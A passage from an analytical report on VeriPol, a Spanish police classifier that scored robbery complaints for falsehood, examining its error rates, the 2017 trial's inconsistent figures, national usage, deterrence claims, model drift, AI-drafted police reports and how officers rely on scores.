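Their other suggestion, ranking reports by score, avoids choosing a threshold. Suppose a station receives 500 robbery reports a year and has time to call back 20 complainants. If 20 of the 500 reports are false, the 20 highest scores should include about 14 of them, by the same rough method. If only 5 are false, the top 20 will include about 4 false reports and 16 from real victims. Ranking makes good use of limited time, but it selects 20 complainants even in a year when hardly any reports are false.

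### One complaint in twenty

The share of reports that VeriPol flagged is one of the few figures that the police could have published without knowing who had lied. It depends on the base rate as follows:

share flagged = b × s + (1 − b) × f

If no report were false, b would be zero and the share of reports flagged would equal f. At the published false-positive rate, VeriPol should therefore flag at least 9.7% of reports, and more if some complainants lie. But a source at the Interior Ministry told AlgorithmWatch that it flagged about one in 20. Putting 5% into the formula gives a base rate of minus 6%, which is impossible. Chance in the original test does not explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate goes no lower than about 7%.

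The source may have counted only high scores as flags. At the official base rate, a threshold with a false-positive rate of 2% would flag 4.9% of reports, or about one in 20. But the police told Martínez Garay and her colleagues that they had not set a score above which officers had to investigate further, so it is unclear what threshold the source could have meant.

More likely, the source confused flags with concluded cases. Of the 49,702 complaints that VeriPol processed in 2019, 2,338 (4.7%) led to a case for simulating a crime. The police did not base those cases on VeriPol's result alone, so the figure doesn't measure how many complaints it flagged. Martínez Garay and her colleagues nevertheless treat 4.7% as the share flagged.

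VeriPol's error rates in use may also have differed from those in the test. The police added about a thousand reports to the training data in the first year, and if most of them were true, the retrained model would generally have given lower scores. The complaints may have differed too. The National Police recorded only 29,357 robberies in 2019, so many of the 49,702 complaints must have concerned other thefts or older cases. AlgorithmWatch lists pickpocketing among the crimes that VeriPol covered.

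Martínez Garay and her colleagues argue that if VeriPol flagged only one report in 20, either far fewer reports are false than the developers' estimate of 57%, or VeriPol misses most of the false ones. By the formula, the base rate could be at most 5.4% if the sensitivity is 93%, and the sensitivity could be at most 9% if the base rate is 57%. But if the one-in-20 figure refers to concluded cases, it supports neither conclusion, because the police may have flagged many more complaints and never followed them up.

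In December 2024 Civio asked the ministry what percentage of complaints VeriPol had judged false, and the ministry refused to provide it. With that figure, it would have been possible to estimate the base rate of false complaints. If the published error rates still held, 13% would have pointed to a base rate of about 4%, and 20% to a base rate of about 12%.

### Weighing wrong flags against missed lies

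The best threshold depends on how the harm of doubting a victim compares with the harm of believing a liar. Suppose that the first is k times as bad as the second, and that a report has a probability p of being false. Acting on it does more good than harm only if p is greater than k × (1 − p), which means that

p > k / (k + 1)

If doubting a victim and missing a lie are equally bad, an officer should act when the corrected probability that a report is false is above 50%. If doubting a victim is four times as bad, that probability has to be above 80%. The National Police has said it would rather miss some lies than disbelieve a victim, which implies a threshold above 50%. At the official base rate, a corrected probability of 50% corresponds to a VeriPol score of about 96%, and one of 80% to a score of about 99%.

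The value of k depends on what the officer does next. Even a precision of 28% could justify a polite phone call about the stolen handset, but not an accusation or a decision to stop looking for the robber.

Martínez Garay and her colleagues give several reasons why wrong flags may have done limited harm. The police solve few robberies by strangers anyway, so a victim whose case they drop often loses little, and the courts now rarely convict anyone of inventing a robbery. But the harm would grow with the number of reports scored. If VeriPol scored all of the roughly 30,000 street robberies reported in Spain each year, it would flag about 2,800 real victims at the published error rate. The researchers also worry that if VeriPol wrongly flagged people who speak little Spanish more often than others, those people would lose trust in the police and stop reporting robberies.

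The National Research Council advised agencies that used the polygraph at all to treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed further investigation. Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests too, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive. A second police interview is a doubtful equivalent, because people are barely better than chance at recognising lies. Phone records would be a better follow-up. If the complainant's SIM card was still working in the allegedly stolen handset a day after the robbery, the police would have evidence that didn't depend on VeriPol or an admission.

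## Evidence from the 2017 trial and from national use

The precision figures above assume that the error rates measured on reports from 2015 also hold in police stations. The only published test on live cases, the trial of June 2017, appears to show much higher precision. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues concluded from it that VeriPol's precision was at least 83.54%, compared with the 28% calculated for the official base rate.

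### What happened in Murcia and Málaga

Visiting experts supervised the trial, which ran in ten police departments for one working week in the Murcia area and one in the Málaga area. Because VeriPol scored the open robbery cases from 2017 as well as new reports, the officers had more than five months of unsolved complaints to choose from. They questioned people whose reports had scored high and closed a case as false only if the complainant admitted lying.

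The developers give two different counts of the cases closed, one in their text and one in their table.

| | Closed as false, text | Closed as false, table | Average for June, 2008–2016 | Cases closed as a share of people questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murcia | 25 | 31 | 3.33 | 81.58% |
| Málaga | 39 | 49 | 12.14 | 84.78% |
| Both | 64 | 80 | 15.47 | 83.54% |

The percentages do not show which counts are right. Murcia's 81.58% matches the table's 31 admissions from 38 people and cannot come from 25 admissions. Málaga's 84.78% matches the text's 39 admissions from 46 people and cannot come from 49. The combined 83.54% appears to be an average of the two percentages, weighted by the table's 31 and 49. Dividing total admissions by total people gives 70 out of 84, or 83.33%.

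Some complainants may have confessed after the week ended, and the developers may then have updated only some of their results. Liberatore and colleagues' separate account of the trial gives 31 and 49, without percentages. The Málaga average of 12.14 cannot come from nine whole numbers but can come from seven, so two years may be missing. None of this changes the result much, but nobody can reconstruct the trial from what its organisers published.

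### Why 83.54% is not a lower bound on precision

The developers reason that some liars may have refused to confess, so the real share of false reports must be at least as high as the share of admissions. That is correct for the people the officers questioned, if the admissions were true. But precision covers all flagged reports, and the officers may not have questioned everyone whose report VeriPol flagged.

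Suppose VeriPol flagged 200 reports, of which 100 were false. Officers read the files, called back the 84 people whose stories looked weakest, and obtained 70 admissions. The officers' success rate would be 83% (70 of 84), while VeriPol's precision would be 50% (100 of 200). The admissions alone would prove only that at least 35% of the flagged reports (70 of 200) were false.

The officers had good reason to be selective, since they had a week in each city and little to gain from re-interviewing someone whose friend saw the robbery. They were also there because they were good at spotting false reports. The 83% therefore measures the combined performance of the software, the officers' choice of cases and their questioning, and does not show how much VeriPol contributed.

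Martínez Garay and her colleagues point out that the developers did not publish how many cases VeriPol scored or how many it marked as false. But they make the same mistake about the denominator when they write that in Murcia the complainant confessed in 81.58% of the cases VeriPol had marked as false. Civio repeats the mistake with the combined figure. The developers also do not report the cut-off for a "high" score. If the officers only considered scores above 90%, for example, their results would be weak evidence about a report that scored 60%.

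If 83.54% were the precision of VeriPol's flags, then with the published sensitivity and false-positive rate, about 35% of the reports scored in the trial would have to be false. That would not have surprised the developers, who thought the national share might be 57%. Unsolved cases should also contain a higher proportion of false reports than all reports do, because the police have already removed the robberies they could prove. Still, 35% is almost nine times the official rate, and selection by the officers would explain the high success rate even if fewer of the reports were false.

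The trial provides no estimate of sensitivity or the false-positive rate. Estimating sensitivity would have required checking the low-scoring reports for lies, and the developers describe no such check.

### One week compared with an average June

The developers also give the number of false reports found. In one week, officers in Murcia closed 31, more than nine times the average for an entire June, and officers in Málaga closed 49, four times the average. The comparison disadvantages VeriPol in one respect, because it compares a week with a month.

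In another respect it greatly overstates the improvement, because the officers were working through a backlog, which a department can clear only once. Spread over the five months or so in which people filed the complaints, the 31 admissions in Murcia come to about six a month and the 49 in Málaga to about nine. These were on top of any false reports that the police had already exposed that year. If an average June is typical of other months, the trial raised the monthly total from about 3 to 9 in Murcia and from about 12 to 21 in Málaga, which is still a big improvement.

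Besides the software, the departments had visiting experts that week, a short course and instructions to go back over old cases, and they knew that headquarters was interested in the result. Ten departments under the same conditions but without VeriPol might also have found dozens of false reports. The trial had no such control group, so nobody knows how many of the 80 admissions resulted from using the program.

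Liberatore and colleagues called the trial a "huge success", citing the number of cases closed and a favourable survey of 21 participants. They write that the trial persuaded the head of the National Police to go ahead with installing VeriPol in the police reporting system.

### How much the police used VeriPol

The figures for national use come from the Interior Ministry, through AlgorithmWatch, and from the police, through Martínez Garay's team.

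| Period | Complaints processed | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 to October 2020 | about 84,000 | about 3,500 |
| 2019 | 49,702 | 4,142 |
| January to October 2022 | 3,762 | 376 |

By 2022 the police were using VeriPol less than a tenth as often as in 2019.

The 2019 figure is about 19,000 higher than the number of robberies that the National Police recorded that year. Repeated queries could explain some of the excess, but it is more likely that officers also used VeriPol on reports of other thefts, such as pickpocketing. The ministry told AlgorithmWatch that VeriPol had processed about a third of the complaints in the categories it covered. A third of robbery complaints would be only about 10,000 a year, so those categories must have included far more than robbery.

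If officers did use VeriPol on a third of robbery complaints, about four-fifths of the complaints it assessed in 2019 involved kinds of crime missing from its training data. Victims of pickpockets usually notice nothing at the time and cannot describe the thief, which VeriPol's model of robbery reports associates with lying. Nobody has published error rates for such complaints.

The number of false reports linked to VeriPol that year has a similar problem, because the 2,338 cases for simulating a crime are almost twice the 1,212 false robbery reports in the police series. The rest presumably concerned other thefts, unless the two sources counted differently.

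### The 511 false reports of 2022

The 2022 figures are easy to misread. Civio writes that VeriPol analysed 3,762 complaints, "of which police determined 511 to be false". That would be a hit rate of 13.6%, about three times the 2019 figure.

But the police told Martínez Garay and her colleagues that the 511 were all the false robbery reports they had detected that year by any means. They could not tell how many of these reports officers had run through VeriPol, so the number could be anything from none to all 511.

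A rough calculation suggests that it was much nearer the bottom of that range. The 3,762 queries amount to at most 18% of the robbery complaints the National Police recorded up to October. If officers had chosen complaints for VeriPol regardless of whether they looked suspicious, it would have processed about 90 of the 511 false reports. If they mainly used it when they already had doubts, it would have processed more, but their doubts would also have helped to detect those reports.

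### Whether VeriPol deterred false reports

The police announced VeriPol in a press release on 27 October 2018 that gave its two aims as discouraging false complaints and saving police resources, according to *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023). That document is a decision by Spain's transparency authority, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno.

In March 2019 Commissioner Francisco Álvarez Fernández told the press that the percentage of reports found to be false had dropped by 40% in the first two months of the year, compared with earlier years. He said the publicity might have deterred people from filing false reports. Another news report in April repeated the 40% figure and added that the police did not want to give VeriPol all the credit.

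The police later sent Martínez Garay's team the annual figures.

| Year | Robberies | False robbery reports | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 34,711 | 1,636 | 4.50% |
| 2015 | 31,832 | 1,685 | 5.03% |
| 2016 | 31,364 | 1,380 | 4.21% |
| 2017 | 30,631 | 1,259 | 3.95% |
| 2018 | 28,026 | 1,306 | 4.45% |
| 2019 | 29,357 | 1,212 | 3.96% |
| 2020 | 21,386 | 640 | 2.91% |
| 2021 | 24,764 | 727 | 2.85% |
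| 2022 (to October) | 20,959 | 510 | 2.38% |

The police gave the 2022 total as 511 in a meeting and 510 in this series. Each share is false reports divided by the sum of both columns, because the police delete a robbery from their database when they record it as invented. They warned that the robbery figures were incomplete for Catalonia, the Basque Country and Navarre. The shares are therefore incomplete for those regions too, although the police described them as covering every province.

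Over the whole period the share fell by almost half, but the timing does not fit well with VeriPol as the cause. The decline began after 2015, three years before the launch. In 2019, the first full year of national use and the most publicized, the share was 3.96%, almost the same as in 2017 (3.95%). It was lower than in 2018, but the number of false reports fell by only 7%, a smaller drop than in 2016 or 2017.

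A 40% drop in January and February could fit an annual drop of 7% only if the other ten months were about the same as the year before. The early publicity may have had an effect that soon wore off. The commissioner may also have been looking at incomplete figures. Exposing a false report takes time, so in March the database would still have listed some of the false reports made in January and February as robberies.

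The number of robbery complaints provides a separate test of deterrence. If 57% of complaints were false, as the developers estimated, and VeriPol had deterred 40% of those, the total would have fallen by 23%. Instead it rose by 4% between 2018 and 2019. Real robberies would have had to increase by about 64% in a single year to hide the effect. If the share of false complaints was near the official figure, a 40% fall in them would reduce the total by less than 2%, too little to notice. These figures are therefore compatible with deterrence on a small scale, but the police cannot have been right about both the high rate of false reports and the 40% fall.

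### The pandemic

The largest drop came in 2020, when Spain was under strict lockdown from March to May. Robberies fell by 27% that year, as one would expect with the streets empty, but false reports fell by 47%. People may have realised that a story about a street robbery would sound odd during a lockdown. Officers may also have had less time or opportunity to call complainants back.

These explanations fit 2021 less well. Robberies recovered that year to 84% of their 2019 level, but false reports recovered to only 60%. Something other than the lockdown was keeping the number of recorded false reports down.

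VeriPol could have caused the decline, since deterrence depends on what people believe and not on how often officers use the tool. But most of the favourable press coverage dates from 2018 and 2019. Martínez Garay and her colleagues, who spent months looking for information about VeriPol, at times doubted whether the police were using it at all. People who invented robberies in 2022 are unlikely to have known more than these researchers did. The police told the team that they could not attribute the decline to deterrence, although deterrence might explain part of it.

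### A change in the law

A less visible change gave the police a reason to record fewer false reports, whether or not people were filing fewer. Before 2015, someone who invented a robbery could be guilty even if the police realised the story was false before it reached a judge. *Boletin Acceso a la Carrera Judicial* (2022), a bulletin from the judges' association Jueces para la Democracia, explains that the courts treated this as an attempted offence, because the complainant had done everything needed to start court proceedings and only the officers' alertness had prevented them.

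The 2015 reform removed the basis for that argument. Its preamble, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2015), lists new rules on when the police send cases without a known offender to judges and prosecutors. The police now normally keep such cases on file, so a false complaint about unknown robbers would not reach a judge even if the police believed it. The complainant has therefore not attempted anything that could succeed.

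The courts took several years to make this clear. Martínez Garay and her colleagues date the leading Supreme Court judgment to 2018, but the three judgments they list are from June 2020, March 2022 and May 2022. The Ministerio de Justicia describes the 2020 judgment as an in-depth analysis of article 457 after the reform. The May 2022 judgment, the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 485/2022* (2022), found that a complaint of this kind cannot cause court proceedings and so is not a crime. The court was still applying the rule on 14 October 2024, a week before the police stopped using VeriPol. In the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 864/2024* (2024), issued that day, it acquitted a person who had falsely reported the theft of a mobile phone.

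After the reform, an admission was much less useful to a detective because it would rarely lead to a conviction for the false report itself. It could still close a case and correct the statistics, and it might expose insurance fraud, which remains a crime. Martínez Garay and her colleagues suggest that officers may therefore have put less effort into identifying false reports. The recorded number of false reports would then fall even if people lied as often as before.

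The dates fit this explanation fairly well. Recorded false reports fell by 18% in 2016, the year after the reform, and by 47% in 2020, the year of the first listed judgment. But they rose slightly in 2018, and the 2020 judgment came out during the pandemic, so we cannot use the annual figures to separate the two causes.

Convictions allow a better comparison. Those under Article 456, which covers false accusations against a named person, can serve as a rough control because the complaints have a known suspect and still go to a judge, and VeriPol was not designed to detect them.

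| Convictions | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating a crime (article 457) | 3,031 | 2,060 | 899 |
| False accusation (article 456) | 560 | 502 | 286 |
| Ratio of the two | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

Convictions for both offences fell, and those for simulation fell faster. The ratio of simulation convictions to those for the other offence dropped by 24% in the three years before VeriPol could have had much effect and by 23% in the three years after. If VeriPol had discouraged many people from inventing crimes, the ratio should have fallen faster after 2018. The comparison is imperfect, since convictions come months or years after the complaint, and article 457 covers all invented crimes reported to any police force. Still, it suggests that whatever was reducing these convictions began before the launch.

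### When a rise and a fall both count as success

In 2017 the developers took a rise in detected false reports as proof that VeriPol worked. In 2019 the police took a fall as a sign of the same thing. Martínez Garay and her colleagues call this paradoxical, but the two claims can both be true, because the recorded number depends on two things:

false reports recorded = false reports filed × share that the police expose

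A good detector should increase the share of false reports that police expose, and publicity about it should reduce the number filed. During the trial the public did not yet know about VeriPol, so detection could rise without any deterrence. After the launch, deterrence could have outweighed better detection, so that police exposed fewer false reports overall.

A rise, a fall or no change in the recorded number of false reports would each be consistent with VeriPol working. For example, if VeriPol doubled the share of false reports that police expose and halved the number filed, the recorded number would stay the same, as it would if VeriPol had no effect.

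The trial gives some idea of how large the first effect should have been. Detection rose by about 70% in Málaga and by more in Murcia, after allowing for the backlog. If VeriPol caused this and officers later used it on a third of robbery complaints, the number of false reports recorded nationally should have risen by about a quarter, from 1,259 in 2017 to nearly 1,600. The police recorded 1,212 in 2019. Either people filed almost a quarter fewer false reports than two years earlier, or the improvement seen in the trial did not carry over to ordinary police work. The second explanation seems more likely, because ordinary stations had no visiting experts and no drive to clear a backlog.

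Differences between provinces are a more useful measure. The developers' experts believed they came from differences in officers' skill and priorities. If so, a shared tool should narrow them whether lying becomes more or less common. According to figures the police sent Martínez Garay's team, the standard deviation between provinces fell from 6.00 percentage points in 2018 to 3.10 in 2022.

But the share of false reports was falling everywhere, and that alone makes the differences between provinces smaller. The spread divided by the national share was 1.13 in 2017, 1.35 in 2018, 1.14 in 2019 and 1.30 in 2022. This ratio shows no clear trend, so provinces remained about as unequal as before VeriPol.

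### A trial that could have decided the matter

A better trial would have needed few extra resources, because the software was already running and the police receive many robbery complaints. VeriPol would have scored every new complaint at the participating stations but shown investigators the score for only half of them, chosen at random. The training, visiting experts and time per case would have been the same for both halves, so any difference in the number of false reports exposed would have been due to the score.

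The police would need about 1,900 complaints in each half to detect an increase from 4% to 6% in the share of reports exposed as false (with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). In 2017 the National Police received that many robbery complaints about every six weeks. Investigators who saw some of the scores might learn which stories VeriPol rates as likely to be false and use that knowledge in cases where they hadn't seen a score. The police could avoid this by assigning whole stations at random, but they would then need more complaints.

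To measure precision, officers would have to investigate every report in a random sample of the flagged reports, not only the ones that look promising. With a sample of 200, the margin of error would be at most seven percentage points. The investigators should not know the scores, and they should look for evidence such as phone records before they ask for an admission. Mixing in an equal number of unflagged reports would keep them from guessing that everyone on their list was a suspect. It would also show how much more often flagged reports turn out to be false than unflagged ones.

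Measuring sensitivity would take a lot of work. If 4% of reports are false and VeriPol catches 93% of them, only about one unflagged report in 300 is false, so investigators would have to check some 3,000 unflagged reports to find ten false ones. If false reports are as common as the developers believed, investigators would find ten much sooner, which would help to settle the argument about the base rate.

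Testing whether VeriPol deters false complaints needs a different design, because a news story can't be limited to a random half of a city's complainants. The police announced the tool to the whole country at once, but they could have introduced and advertised it province by province, in random order, and investigated a random sample of complaints in each province before and after. Those samples would estimate how many complaints were false, including those the police would otherwise have missed. Provinces still without VeriPol would have gone through the same pandemic and change in the law, so their figures would show how much of any decline had other causes.

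## How accuracy decays when reports change

Even a well-designed trial measures a classifier's accuracy only on complaints from one period. Robbers, victims, liars and officers later change their habits while the classifier's weights stay the same, so the measured accuracy gradually stops applying. Machine-learning researchers call this drift, which takes three main forms.

| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Repair |
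|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | The subjects and words that appear in reports | The chance that a report with a given wording is false | Add labeled examples of the new reports |
| Concept drift | The way false reports differ from true ones | The base rate, in the simplest case | Replace old labeled reports with new ones |
| Base-rate drift | The share of reports that are false | The typical wording of each group | Correct the probabilities for the new base rate |

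Phones are an obvious source of input drift. Of VeriPol's 130 published variables, 13 concern phones, phone contracts or cash. One is "Grand", from a Samsung phone of the early 2010s. Once nobody owns that phone, the variable contributes nothing, and the model has no weight for the names of newer phones. Most of the other variables, such as "neck", "to grab" and "doctor", should stay useful for longer, so input drift alone might not reduce accuracy much.

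Concept drift is more serious. If liars learn that detectives distrust vague stories, they may invent more detail, which then stops being a sign of honesty. A change in real robberies can have the same effect. For long periods in 2020 and 2021, Spain required face masks in the street, so many victims could not have described a robber's face. A true complaint that would be rated 50% likely to be false with the words "beard" and "would recognise" is rated 65% likely to be false without them, if nothing else changes.

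A classifier's precision, the share of flagged reports that are actually false, changes with the base rate of false reports, even if the wording of reports stays the same. In the police figures, the share of robbery reports exposed as false fell from 5.03% in 2015 to 2.38% in 2022. At VeriPol's published error rates, that fall would lower its precision from 34% to 19%. Precision is easy to recalculate for a new base rate, but the police do not know the current one.

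### Why nobody updated VeriPol

Recalibrating VeriPol requires newly labelled reports, and an experienced officer spent two years labelling the original ones. Once the new labels exist, a computer can refit the weights quickly. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues wrote that VeriPol could be "automatically recalibrated without human effort", but they were comparing it with crime-forecasting tools that need staff to type in data, whereas VeriPol extracts its variables from the text.

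The police added about a thousand reports during VeriPol's first year of national use and then stopped. They told Martínez Garay and her colleagues that the developers had let them use the program for free but wanted payment for monitoring and updating it. Payment required a formal agreement on each side's obligations and the sums involved. In November 2022 the agreement was still going through the administration, and the police did not know when it would be ready.

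The police also argued that VeriPol was certainly worthwhile because it had cost them nothing, so catching even one false report that officers missed would be a net gain. The Valencia team replied that installation and training had taken many working hours, and that the proposed agreement would add a direct cost. They doubted that an update was worth paying for if false reports were as rare as the police's own figures suggested. The police also did not count the harm to honest complainants, which grows if an ageing model flags more of them.

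The police recognised the danger. They said that the objects robbers most often steal may change over the years, and that they did not want to encourage the use of VeriPol until somebody updated it. This precaution was sensible but weak, because officers could still run the program on any complaint, and some did, although far less often than before.

### Publishing the cues

The developers acknowledge in their paper's abstract that someone could also learn from the patterns in the model how to file a false report undetected. The Interior Ministry, by contrast, keeps secret the algorithm behind VioGén, a police tool that estimates the danger to victims of gender violence. It told Martínez Garay's team that secrecy was necessary so that nobody could hack or trick the algorithm.

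Secrecy is a serious problem in a tool that casts doubt on victims. VeriPol's developers published its weights, so outsiders can see that the word "Chinese" changes a score and calculate how much an officer's choice of verb matters. Without the weights, the public would have only the accuracy figure.

Publishing the VeriPol paper probably helped few liars. According to the developers, most people who file false robbery reports have no criminal record, and such people seem unlikely to study a technical paper first. Complainants also do not control the officer's wording, and the police changed the model after the paper appeared. Civio asked the developers for the original Spanish word list but did not receive it, so it used the English translations to build a public game about VeriPol, which the police had by then stopped using. The game's word list treats a higher weight as a greater influence,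 although the developers warn that weights for different types of variable are not comparable.

People who file false reports would be more likely to adapt to a classifier if it were widely used and they had a strong financial motive to beat it. General-purpose chatbots have also made it easy to invent plausible detail, even if no one publishes a list of cues. Honest people may adapt too. A victim who has heard that vague complaints look false might guess at details he did not see, which would make a true report less accurate.

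A compromise would be to publish the test results and error rates, and give the exact weights only to independent auditors. But a classifier that works only while its cues are secret is fragile, because officers who use it every day will learn the cues and may reveal them. Evidence that the police can check, such as phone records, loses much less of its value when liars know about it.

### Reports drafted by AI

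Some police officers no longer write the first draft of their reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an AI system that receives information about an incident and drafts an account of what the officer did and saw, which the officer must then review. Some systems work from body-worn or dashboard cameras and others from an officer's dictation, according to a California State Assembly analysis of a bill on the subject.

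The best-known product is Axon's Draft One, which drafts police reports from body-camera audio. Axon advertises that it halves the time officers spend writing. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried it for three months and decided not to keep it. The article's headline says that the reports don't save time. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a "small but growing number" of departments using AI for reports in that state.

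The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, refuses any police narrative written with AI assistance, according to EFF, a digital rights group. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported in November that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office in Arizona had emailed a warning to police agencies.

These American systems mostly produce an officer's account of an incident, while VeriPol scored complaints that officers took down from complainants. The British paper *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) lists possible police uses for language models that are closer to VeriPol's material, including putting a victim's statement into chronological order, suggesting questions for a victim and identifying points that a statement has not addressed. VeriPol probably never scored an AI-drafted complaint, but a successor might score many.

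A classifier trained on officers' prose could fail on drafts written by software, even if complainants told the same stories as before. VeriPol gives a weight of 6.86 to the number of sentences divided by the number of words. If officers averaged 40 words a sentence and the software averaged 15, the shorter sentences alone would raise a score of 50% to 57%. If the software also began each complaint with a phrase such as "on the day of", the added word "day" would raise the score to 68%.

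If drafting software raised every complaint's score by this amount, VeriPol's false-positive rate would rise from about 10% to about 16%. At the official base rate, its precision would fall from 28% to about 20%. This rough calculation assumes that the scores of true and false reports form two bell curves, as in the earlier estimates for stricter thresholds, and that the percentages were accurate on the original corpus. The order of the complaints would not change. But if officers wrote some of a station's complaints and software drafted others, the software-drafted ones would move up the ranking, whether or not the complainants were lying.

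The software can also change which facts enter a report. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) presents a system that drafts reports from automatic transcripts of body-camera audio. Where the transcript lacks information, the draft contains a marker that the officer must edit before continuing. If the software marks a missing description of the robber, the officer may add one from memory or write that the complainant could not give one. VeriPol would treat the first as a sign of honesty and the second as a sign of lying.

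A supplier could change the style of every report overnight by replacing its language model or revising the prompt (the detailed instructions that control how the model writes), whereas officers' habits change slowly. Suppliers may also have their own reasons to prefer certain wording. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that companies could train their AI to leave out the use of their own products or make those products look good.

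AI drafting might eventually help lie detection, because a draft made from a recording could keep more of the complainant's own words and less of the officer's private doubts. Developers would need to train a new classifier on labeled AI-drafted complaints, so they would first have to identify which complaints were drafted by AI. According to Policing Insight, some police chiefs whose officers used Draft One did not know which reports used it, because officers pasted the text into their reports.

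Since 1 January 2026, California has required a disclosure on every page of an AI-drafted police report. Departments must also keep the original draft and the recording it was based on, according to Police1. Researchers could use these records to run a classifier on both the AI's draft and the officer's edited version of the same report, and measure how much the editing changes the score.

### Detecting drift when labels arrive late or never

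The simplest way to detect a fall in accuracy is to compare recent scores with the truth. For robbery reports, the truth may take months to emerge, and in most cases it never does. The reports that do get labeled are mainly ones that somebody already doubted, perhaps because of the score. If people who file false reports find a way to get low scores, officers may stop investigating them, and the classifier's record will not show the drop in accuracy.

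The police could monitor inputs without labelling new complaints as true or false. Each month they would compare new complaints with the training reports on average length, sentence length and the frequency of each scored word, and measure the share of words that did not appear in those reports. They would also track the share of complaints flagged, which should be 13% at the official base rate and the published error rates. With as many complaints as VeriPol processed in a typical month of 2019, chance would move that share by about one percentage point in either direction, so a jump to 16% would be a clear warning. At the 2022 volume, chance could move it by more than three points.

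This kind of alarm cannot show whether accuracy has fallen, because the share flagged would rise if officers began writing shorter sentences or if more people lied. Input monitoring can also miss the most damaging changes. If one liar in five learned to write a complaint that looked honest, the share flagged would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, which is within the normal monthly variation even at the 2019 volume.

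The police would therefore also need to investigate a random sample of complaints, whatever their scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 10% to 15%, at the 5% significance level, they would need about 320 confirmed robberies. If they could confirm only 15% of sampled complaints as real robberies, they would need to sample about 2,100 complaints, though careful investigation should confirm a larger share. The confirmed cases would over-represent robberies that are easy to prove, but if the police selected and investigated the sample in the same way each year, a rise in the false-positive rate would still be evidence that the classifier had become less accurate.

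Scheduled retesting takes less work because it uses cases that the police have already closed. Once a year, they would score the previous year's closed cases with the existing model, and only then add them to the training data. The cases should be at least several months old, since otherwise some false reports will still count as true. The police could have run such a test on the thousand or so reports added in VeriPol's first year, and it would have measured accuracy to within about two percentage points. They apparently never did, since nobody carried out any new studies.

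Finally, before the police start using the classifier, they should write a rule for when to switch it off. The rule could set a maximum false-positive rate and require a new test whenever the reporting template or drafting software changes. Because labels arrive slowly, the approval should also expire automatically. If approval had lasted 12 months from VeriPol's last update, it would have expired by October 2020, four years before the police stopped using the program.

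An automatic expiry date could shut down a classifier that still works, so police would miss some false reports until they retested it. That harm is small when officers can still investigate any complaint they doubt. For small forces, the testing would be a bigger problem. About three-quarters of American law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and very few have IT specialists. A national body or a group of forces would have to pool the small forces' cases and run the tests for them.

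## How officers use a score that does not bind them

When outsiders ask about VeriPol's possible errors, the police reply that an officer always decides what to do with a complaint. They said this, for example, when Martínez Garay and her colleagues asked about complaints translated from other languages. A wrong flag harms nobody if the investigator recognises the mistake and keeps looking for the robber.

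This defence is partly right, because VeriPol could not close a case or charge anyone. But it depends on the assumptions that officers can tell when the score is wrong, that they feel free to ignore it, and that a second round of questions does an honest victim little harm. Martínez Garay and her colleagues don't accept that a non-binding score solves the problem, because they fear that a high percentage can influence an officer even when no rule requires the officer to act on it.

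### Instructions and training

The police left VeriPol optional and set no score that required further inquiries, because they feared that officers would turn against a compulsory tool and knew that nobody had yet evaluated it in daily use.

One group of experts trained 670 officers at 21 police headquarters, and those officers were then supposed to train their colleagues. About 240 stations had access to the program in 2020, so there were on average fewer than three of these officers per station. Officers only had to press a button to run the program, so the courses mainly covered the second interview, including how to detect lies and how to politely question someone who may be innocent. The police's description of the courses does not mention how to interpret a percentage, so officers may not have learned that, at the official base rate, a score of 80% means roughly a 13% chance that the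 complaint is false.

According to AlgorithmWatch, part of the training taught officers to write complaints in a way that VeriPol could process. If so, the training changed the texts that the software scored, and nobody measured its accuracy on complaints written this way.

Officers' opinions of the program varied. After the 2017 trial, 21 participants answered a voluntary, anonymous questionnaire and agreed that VeriPol was useful, easy to use and worth extending to other crimes. They had just spent a week closing old cases with help from visiting experts, and the police never surveyed users again.

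The later evidence is less favourable but limited. The Valencia team obtained the views of three officers, two through intermediaries. One called VeriPol a good tool. The other two considered it unreliable, and one of them said his office did not use it for that reason. Officers from a police union and a campaigning police association told AlgorithmWatch that many colleagues had no proper training and that the program did not fit into daily work at a station.

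Accounts conflict on whether the police station in Vigo ever used VeriPol. Citing the newspaper La Voz de Galicia, Civio writes that the station had used it since 2018 but later could not, because its officers lacked training. But Martínez Garay and her colleagues quote the newspaper's article of 30 August 2020, in which sources at the station say that nobody had installed the program, so nobody had trained the staff and no one there knew how it worked. Civio therefore seems to have misread its source.

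Many officers evidently ignored VeriPol altogether. That is little evidence about the officers who did use it, and the police kept no record of how often a score led to a second interview or changed an investigator's mind.

### Following, ignoring and agreeing

Reliance is how much officers let the score change what they do. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) write in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* that an officer would ideally know when to follow an AI recommendation, when to reject it and when to cross-check it. Officers over-rely on the score if they follow it even when it is wrong, and neglect it if they ignore it even when it is right. In selective agreement, officers accept the score only when it matches their own view.

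Suppose that a station receives 1,000 complaints, of which 100 are false, and that VeriPol's published error rates hold. Without the program, an investigator would doubt 28% of the false complaints and 20% of the true ones. These two percentages are invented, but they would make him right 54% of the time on an equal mix of true and false complaints, which is the usual average for people judging whether someone is lying. Suppose also that he calls back everyone he ends up suspecting.

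| How the investigator uses the score | False reports called back | True reports called back | Share of callbacks that are false | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every flag (over-reliance) | 93 | 87 | 52% | 91% |
| Ignores the score (neglect) | 28 | 180 | 13% | 75% |
| Accepts it only when it matches his view (selective agreement) | 28 | 180 | 13% | 75% |
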